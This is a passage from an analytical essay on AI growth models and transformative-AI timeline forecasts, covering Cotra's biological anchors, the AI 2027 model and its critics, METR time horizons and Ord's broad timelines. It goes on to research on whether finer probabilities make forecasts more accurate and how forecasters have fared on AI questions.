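His first two complaints apply directly to AI growth models. The elasticity of substitution can change a result as much as the discount rate does, though better data could pin down the elasticity, whereas the discount rate is partly an ethical choice. The speed of automation is the counterpart of the damage equation. Jones and Tonetti measured it by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in past decades. Halving that rate cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

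The modellers are fairly open about these uncertainties. Jones and Tonetti call their own measurement "heroic", describe their simulations as inherently speculative, and warn on the front of their January draft that the numbers would change. Acemoglu repeatedly asks readers to treat his figures with caution. Growiec and Prettner list the physical limits they leave out. Other people then quote the results without these warnings. Coey's early March essay cites a 4% gain in output by 2040 as the economists' view. That figure comes from the January draft, and by the end of March the paper's abstract no longer included it.

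Weyant probably has the best reply to Pindyck on this point. The bottleneck formula predicts GDP poorly, but unlike the word "transformative", it shows why unlimited software might do surprisingly little for the economy and which measurement would change that conclusion.

### Where institutions enter the equations

Most of these models treat laws, courts and politics as constants or leave them out. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output every year and spend a fixed share of it on research, regardless of wages or elections. Growiec and Prettner judge the outcomes from the standpoint of a benevolent planner acting for all humanity. Erdil and Besiroglu do take regulation seriously, as one of nine arguments against explosive growth, and say that how strongly governments will respond is one of the main questions they can't answer.

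Acemoglu comes closer to including institutions in his calculations. A licensing rule or union contract that kept AI out of some jobs would lower his 23%, though he took that number from a study of costs. He also tries to count AI products that raise GDP while making people worse off, such as addictive social media. Using a survey of students, he estimates that every $53 of revenue from such products leaves users $19 worse off. If these products made up 2% of GDP, the welfare loss would be 0.02 × 19/53, or about 0.72% of GDP. He calls this very speculative, but it shows that a growth model can include a harm that regulators might prevent.

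The constant-elasticity formula can easily represent the effects of institutions, but hardly anyone uses it that way. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, people always perform some small share of tasks, and their examples are mostly jobs that are hard to automate, such as running a kindergarten. A law could also reserve tasks for people. Suppose governments required a human to make decisions in medicine, courts and lending, that these tasks made up 5% of spending, and that AI made everything else unlimited. Output, which would have no ceiling without the law, could then rise to at most 20^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its initial level if no workers moved into the protected jobs. That limit is 3.6 times at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ = 0.5.

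So under the economists' preferred assumptions, a rule covering 5% of the economy could matter more than any further improvement in the machines. Political scientists would have to judge whether governments would pass such a rule and keep it while other countries grew faster without one. Cunningham's table of forecasts covers growth, employment, labour's share of income, consumer surplus and computing power, but not regulation.

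## How computing power is used to date transformative AI

The highest growth projections start from the moment AI can do nearly all work, so anyone planning around them needs a date for that moment. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known attempt to estimate one in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She estimated the year in which a developer could first afford the computing power, or compute, to train a transformative model. She defined a transformative model as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

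She chose compute partly because it seemed to be the main thing holding AI back. Compute is also easy to count in arithmetic operations, whereas data and good ideas have no standard unit.

### From brains to dates

Cotra began by estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making a brain. The answer depends on what counts as making one. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the possibilities she considered, which she called biological anchors.

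| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
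| Neural network, long horizon | As above, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That feedback comes almost immediately when the task is predicting the next word, but might take years when it is planning research projects. Cotra let the horizon range from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so this input alone can change the compute estimate by nine orders of magnitude. She named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

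Next she projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, also up to a limit. Together, these trends would multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by about 2.5 each year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

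Finally, for each year, she added up the probabilities of all the requirements a developer could meet by then. The total was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A rough calculation starts with GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, which took about 10²³ operations to train. With growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, developers reach the lifetime anchor around 2033, the medium-horizon anchor around 2049 and the evolution anchor around 2065. The full model puts 22% of the probability after 2100 because of the limits on the trends and the 10% that Cotra held back.

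In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that she had come to think automating AI research alone would be enough to transform the world. This reduced what AI would need to be able to do to count as transformative, and was unrelated to brains or prices.

### An unknown requirement and a known trend

Suppose transformative AI needs somewhere between today's effective compute and ten orders of magnitude more, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the date is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years. If it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the same uncertainty about compute spreads the date evenly over twenty years.

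Measuring the growth of computing power more precisely would barely narrow the forecast date of transformative AI. The wait is R/g years, where R is the requirement in orders of magnitude above today's level and g is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. If R has a range of ten orders and g is exactly 1, the date has a range of ten years and a standard deviation of 2.89 years. If g is uncertain by about 10%, the standard deviation is 2.94 years. Knowing g exactly would therefore reduce the standard deviation by only about three weeks, while cutting the range for R to five orders would halve it.

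If computing power grows by one order of magnitude a year and four years pass without transformative AI, that rules out the lowest four orders of magnitude in the estimated requirement, and the remaining probability covers six years instead of ten. This provides some evidence about the date, but it accumulates slowly and only while one waits for the event the estimate was meant to predict.

### When the trend is wrong too

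All of that assumes an accurate measurement of the trend. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's biggest mistake was in a trend, not in the anchors. He reports that effective compute, which counts extra operations and better use of them, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected for these years. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had expected.

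Her main evidence on algorithms was a paper about image classifiers. The number of operations needed to reach a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it as directly as they can at a narrow benchmark. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

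If growth is 10.7-fold a year, the back-of-envelope dates become 2025 for the lifetime anchor, 2031 for the medium horizon and 2037 for evolution. Alexander describes a similar result from a fuller model. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in 2023 and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the result was 2030.

People can check growth rates every year, but they won't know how much compute transformative AI requires until someone builds it, so it is too early to conclude that the anchors were sound. Alexander calls 2050 too late because most current forecasts are earlier. This is some evidence, but those forecasts could also be wrong.

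He also argues that the odd anchors did no harm, since the highest and lowest cancel out and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that a method which yields absurd anchors gives no reason to trust the ones in the middle. Nematodes do more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. The reply seems right about the spread, at least. Adding a baseless anchor at each end leaves the median unchanged but widens the range without reflecting any new knowledge. Marius Hobbhahn, another commentator, pointed out that Cotra had entered growth rates as single values, which made the range too narrow, and nobody knows whether the two faults offset each other.

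### AI 2027 and its critic

More recent models extrapolate what AI can do instead of the computing power used to train it. They rely on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a fixed share of the time, usually 50% or 80%. This length is the AI's time horizon.

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend to the time horizon that the two main forecasters thought such a coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic put this horizon at 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland put it at ten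 years.

They gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This can never exceed 45, so the horizon becomes infinite at the same moment whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond, as titotal showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

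The curve also makes the uncertain requirement nearly irrelevant. At 2,000 working hours a year, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to 1.5 months and about 16 to get to ten years. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the two thresholds are reached 28 months apart. On the superexponential curve they are reached 8 months apart, even though the second is 80 times the first. Both gaps leave out the model's allowance for AI speeding up research. A forecaster who adopts this curve therefore removes most of the uncertainty in the previous example by assumption, and the authors gave little argument for the 10%.

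titotal then fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit about equally well, but one reaches infinity by 2030 and the other gives a horizon of a few months. With some licence to ignore inconvenient points, titotal drew six curves that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never, and endorsed none of them. The more elaborate version of the model had a different problem. Its write-up described a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves.

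AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in its model. According to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing everything that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller things, moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group still thought modelling was worthwhile, because the alternative is "vibes" and people have to make decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about the date, even if she refuses to name one. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, also accepts many of the faults but defends using such models.

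That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but not of giving its median to the month, since the median moved by 27 months once people checked the work. The 30% is more useful, because it would matter to a prospective law student even if the true figure were 15%. The authors also stood by superexponential growth. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must eventually reach infinity. This may be a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when or by how much.

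The dates have kept changing. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. In its next update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a new method because it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

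The new method tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up is 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives at a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The required speed-up is less uncertain in this method, but the current one is poorly known. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current speed-up of 1.04 gives 44 months and one of 4 gives 13.

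The group reached similar dates using time horizons, speed-ups and company revenue, and found this somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. They also clarified that their dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so for a minister considering whether to slow it down, the dates are forecasts of what happens if she doesn't.

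### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that made-up numbers will push governments into doing too much about AI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that they led a funder to do too little. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he charged that Cotra's thirty-year median and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate were badly wrong, and that Open Philanthropy promoted them over saner views and let them determine where its money went. He recalled staff telling him in person that Open Philanthropy would use the outlook in the two reports to judge whether to fund MIRI, his research institute. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk had directed substantial sums before ChatGPT came out, and said that evidence of Open Philanthropy merely tolerating dissent would not change his mind.

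The published record only partly supports Yudkowsky's charge. When Cotra posted her draft, she asked people not to share it widely because its conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Yudkowsky had also made the charge against Oxford's effective altruists, and Toby Ord answered that part with data from 2017. That year, eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including Ord, each drew a probability curve for human-level AI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034.

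In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, one participant thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had funded work on scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Another pointed out that Cotra had foreseen billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. A third still put the median for transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, at around 2045, in which case her report has not been refuted.

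A funder can reasonably plan for early scenarios while believing that late ones are more likely, so a published median of 2050 is weak evidence about which scenarios the grants were meant for. But the replies about funding rely on memory, as does Yudkowsky's account of what staff told him. Sorting the old grants by the timelines they were based on would be a better test. The reports did affect what Open Philanthropy's leaders said in public, since Karnofsky used them for the dates he gave on Cold Takes.

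Yudkowsky says he answered Cotra with "I don't know", but added that her timelines were too long. Others in the discussion noted that in 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Being sure that 2050 is too late is also a forecast, even without a number attached.

### What task lengths can date

Forecasters now have much better measurements than Cotra did. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons at 50% success are doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

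Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. At the current pace, that would take 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. If each doubling took seven months, as METR found for 2019–2025, it would take until the middle of 2030. Someone who thinks AI will stay limited to short programming jobs therefore has to explain what will soon break the trend.

The social effects are much harder to date. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and in early 2025 the best model achieved that rate on tasks that take people about an hour. At an 80% success rate, the task length fell to about 15 minutes. Much valuable work also has no checkable answer, although METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

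Employers then have to put the systems to use. Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He takes ten years as a naive median for AI, since it has so far spread faster and may help with its own adoption. If adoption could take anywhere from five to twenty years, that uncertainty matters far more than whether the trend takes 22 months or 43. Laws could delay adoption further, and measurements of coding ability won't predict those laws. US productivity growth stayed modest over a year in which time horizons rose severalfold, which suggests that the link between ability and economic effect is still weak.

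### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks planners should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in 2026, he argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range, and that many of them give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, a leading voice for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. Summarizing this distribution as "four years" would mislead almost everyone who heard it. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood it would say that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", which is slightly unfair but much more accurate than "four years".

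Ord's median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. People can still criticise these numbers, but an interval this wide is hard to mistake for a measurement, and it rules out some bad plans. A minister can't plan around whichever date in the range suits her, just as a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano erupts next year. The minister also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until it is too late to do much.

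He recommends a mix of work that prepares for both early and late arrival of AI. He thinks governments and academics should hedge more against AI arriving soon, when the world is least prepared and few people are working on the problem. The people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on that scenario, and he would like more of them to found research fields, train students or write books.

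He calculates that a book would keep 80% of its value, because it takes about five years to have an effect and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, which is for a somewhat different milestone, it would keep less than half. The two medians are eight years apart, but a book three times as valuable as its author's next-best project is worth writing under either distribution, unless that project gains a great deal from being done early.

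## Whether finer probabilities are more accurate

Cotra rounded her median from 2052 to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Rounding like this may also discard information the forecaster had. Researchers can test for this by rounding old forecasts whose outcomes are known and scoring them again.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether finer probabilities are more accurate, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentages on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

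### What rounding costs

Friedman and his coauthors divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories and moved each forecast to its category's midpoint. They used two, three and seven categories to match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases like "we judge" imply only that something is more likely than not, which makes two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a verbal scale from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven. A forecast of 70% becomes 75% with two categories, 83% with three and 64% with seven.

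They also tried the seven unequal categories that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which are narrow at the ends of the scale ("remote" covers 1–5%). The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became, averaged over the questions.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven official categories | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
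| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Two or three categories are clearly too few for anyone. With seven, most people lose very little, and only the superforecasters lose a lot.

The superforecasters' percentage increases look so large partly because their Brier scores, on which lower is better, were so low to begin with. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal categories turns her 2% into 7.1% and raises her score to 0.0051, which is nearly thirteen times as high but still excellent. Based on medians, rounding to two categories raises scores by very roughly 0.045 for superforecasters and 0.016 for untrained individuals. The superforecasters'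 increase is therefore about three times as large in absolute terms, although their median percentage increase is fourteen times as large.

When superforecasters' estimates are rounded to seven equal categories, most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the ends of the scale, where one category covers everything from 0 to 14%. Their scores on forecasts in that category got 86% worse on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. The official scale also has seven categories but divides the ends more finely, and rounding to it makes their scores only 6.1% worse. A forecaster could therefore convey most of her information with a few words for well-chosen ranges, provided that her listeners know exactly which range each word covers.

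Estimates of AI catastrophe often fall in this bottom category, where 1%, 5% and 10% would count as the same forecast. The study's results are least clear there. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under the logarithmic rule, which severely penalizes misplaced certainty, rounding made the median 7.5% better. Nearly a fifth of all the forecasts were 0 or 100%, and rounding reduced the penalty when these were wrong. Whether someone's 1% is more informative than "under 14%" depends on how closely she resembles a superforecaster rather than other forecasters.

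For each forecaster, the study estimated a threshold, the smallest number of probability categories at which rounding caused no detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters' thresholds averaged 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. Education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted the threshold once the study controlled for accuracy. An hour's training in probability raised it by about two thirds of a category, and working in a team raised it by about a third to a half of a category. People who answered more questions also had higher thresholds, but this may be only because a longer record makes small losses easier to detect.

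**Time horizon.** The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues excluded the easy cases, which were forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made in a question's last two weeks, and split the rest into three equal groups by how long before closing they were made. Rounding generally made the forecasts in all three groups less accurate.

Sorting the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics did little to predict where precision helped. The average question supported about six probability categories, and 42% supported more than seven.

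The forecasters could give any whole percentage, but about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. The study is strong evidence against using phrases like "we judge" and "moderate confidence" in place of numerical probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 37% chance from a 38% chance.

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, thinks rounding is a poor test in any case. Categories of equal width treat 96% and 99.99999% as neighbours, though the second allows for failure 400,000 times less often. In a small set of forecasts, rounding can also improve the score by luck, when it happens to push a forecast towards what occurred. niplav prefers to add random noise to the logarithm of the odds and see how much is needed to make the scores noticeably worse. This treats the ends of the scale better, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as noticeably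 worse.

### Twelve per cent or ten

Suppose an analyst guesses that there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that she should say 12% and explain how shaky the figure is, rather than say "about 10%" to keep people from mistaking her guess for a measurement. For example, she could add that five more hours of work would probably move her estimate by six percentage points, or that a group of superforecasters might say anything from 0 to 45%.

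Part of his case is that listeners can't tell from "about 10%" how uncertain the speaker is, whether she rules out 30%, or whether she has rounded at all. Rounding also causes errors in calculations that use the figure. If the benefit of famine prevention is proportional to the chance of famine, using 10% instead of 12% undervalues it by a sixth, and the errors can add up when someone multiplies several rounded guesses. Rounding each of Carlsmith's six probabilities to the nearest ten points gives a total anywhere from 4.1% to 6.3% instead of 5.1%, depending on whether the 65s and the 95 are rounded up or down. That error is small compared with Carlsmith's own range of 1% to 40%, but he could avoid it with no downside.

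Lewis answers the objection that the extra digit is worthless because rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to the nearest ten points causes no significant loss of accuracy. He replies that the loss is probably real but too small to detect. An analyst who wavers between 10% and 15%, and leans towards 10%, has a reason to say 12%. Her 12% events may happen slightly more often than her 10% events, even if nobody will ever have enough data to prove it. Superforecasters also use these in-between values a lot, and it would be odd if this were one of the few things they did worse than everyone else.

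The arithmetic supports him. If 12% is exactly right, saying 10% adds (0.12 − 0.10)² = 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty. On a single question the gap between the two scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.013. To make the gap twice its standard error, one would need

(2 × 0.013 / 0.0004)² ≈ 4,200 questions,

and the whole tournament had 380. So the lack of a detectable loss is weak evidence that there is none. But an effect that takes thousands of questions to find is also a very small one.

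The other objection is that the gain in accuracy is real but pointless, because a conclusion that changes between 10% and 12% is too fragile to act on. Lewis thinks this confuses deciding whether to look for a better estimate with deciding how to act on the one available. If so much depends on the figure, the analyst should try to improve it. If she can't, she still has to decide, and she will do slightly better on average with the number she believes than with a rounded one.

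The same reasoning shows why resilience is worth reporting. The funder who gives a treaty campaign a 2% chance of success values Grant B at 200 units and Grant A at 100. Suppose a month of research would move her estimate to either 0.5% or 3.5%, with equal chances. In the first case she would switch to Grant A and get 100 units, and in the second she would keep Grant B, now worth 350. The average is 225, so the research is worth 25 units to her. If it could move her estimate only to 1.5% or 2.5%, she would choose Grant B either way, and the research would be worth nothing. She would report 2% in both cases, so a colleague would need to know how resilient her estimate is to decide whether to pay for the research.

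Lewis wants the longer form only for numbers that matter, which would seem to include estimates that affect a funder's budget. He doesn't ask for it from someone going into town who says she will be back in a quarter of an hour.

### From months to decades

A forecast about 2050 looks more than a hundred times as far ahead as the average forecast in the tournament. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe what happens over several years. The questions also had to be clear enough for judges to settle, and many had usable precedents, such as earlier elections, nuclear tests and growth figures.

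EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an October 2026 analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, at horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased on some of the most consequential subjects. This is encouraging about calibration, but forecasters can be well calibrated even if the last digit of their probabilities doesn't improve accuracy.

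A simple model suggests what to expect as questions get harder. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities typically miss the best available ones by e, and rounding to steps of width w adds a further error that is unrelated to her own. Her expected Brier penalty, beyond what even the best forecaster would suffer, is then about

e² + w²/12.

If she typically misses by five points, rounding to the nearest ten raises this excess by a third. If she misses by twenty points, rounding raises it by only 2%. This fits the tournament, where the best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding. For the distant future, where errors are presumably large, it implies that extra digits improve accuracy very little but don't reduce it. So Lewis's advice still holds, but most of the benefit comes from stating how resilient the estimate is.

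The model fails for very small probabilities, where rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would turn both 0.5% and 1.5% into zero. The funder choosing between her two grants needs to tell such probabilities apart, but may have no way to do so.

Nobody yet knows how quickly forecasting skill declines outside ordinary tournament questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The remaining problems Alexander lists include how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, starting with conditional forecasts. Cheap, expert-level forecasts will make that easier to test, but only on questions that resolve.

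### The record on AI

Questions about AI progress are the closest available test of skill at forecasting transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions in 2022. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

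| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. But all four depended on how fast the same kind of model improved, so the forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four.

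Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' figures have an average Brier score of 0.82. Rounding them into seven equal categories would have improved the score slightly, to 0.80, mainly by moving 2.3% up to 7.1%. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four related questions that all came out "yes" can't show that rounding is good in general, but the decimal places clearly mattered far less than the forecasters' mistaken view of the trend.

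Forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts thought machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but they were capturing only 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a funder who pays for a forecast should ask whether it adds anything to a simple extrapolation.

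The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long-run risks. So a funder can't yet use the short-run scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to trust. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, forecasters predicted 1.1 and AI scored 1.13. Forecasts were too low for hacking problems (62% predicted, 82% actual) and simple computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual), and too high for fixing software bugs (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster scored their own predictions, registered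 in December 2024. The predictions were somewhat too high for 2025 benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In the fourth round, covered in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by 2030. AI reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

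*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a later round that asked what the longest METR time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

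*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares many of these forecasts with what happened. Todd is a member of the panel and selected the questions himself, so this is not a full scoring of the panel. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The panel's median expert was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially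 help to by 2040, but that forecast would have given a minister little reason to prepare for a solution in 2026.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. They were also fairly close on how much people would use AI at work. They expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But they mostly underestimated what AI could do and what companies could earn from it.

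Todd attributes some of the misses to a disagreement over trends. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is sensible when either trend could continue, but it guarantees a miss whichever one does. According to Todd, events have since moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts so far, even though critics found serious faults in the model behind it. One outcome isn't enough to vindicate the model, because a poor model can still come close to the truth.

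The panel's surveys also come close to measuring resilience. The panel asked people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages changed by less than half a level, but about a quarter of the participants moved by more than a whole level (15% up and 11% down). A funder who relied on one adviser's answer instead of the average had a fair chance of hearing something quite different nine months later.

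### What the listener hears

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a landing by Cuban exiles would succeed at about 30%, but wrote in a report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman and colleagues open their paper with this story. Kennedy's misreading suggests that their rounding test understates the harm from vague words, because the test assumes that a listener converts each phrase into the middle of the right category.

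Precise numbers can cause a different misunderstanding, by making a guess look well researched. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that whoever gave it is more confident, and prefer that person as an adviser. In ordinary life this is a reasonable inference. Someone who says a train leaves at 10:42, rather than "around quarter to eleven", has probably looked it up. But Lewis's analyst says 12% because it is her best guess, without having looked anything up. If her rival says "roughly 10%" after a month of research, a listener may mistakenly trust her more than the rival.

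Lewis's remedy depends on the listener taking in the second half of the sentence. A specialist who plans to put the figure in a spreadsheet probably will. A minister who hears it in a meeting may remember only "12%", and a newspaper may print only the number. For such audiences, "roughly 10%, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of three" might convey the analyst's belief better than "12%", even though 12% is closer to her actual estimate.

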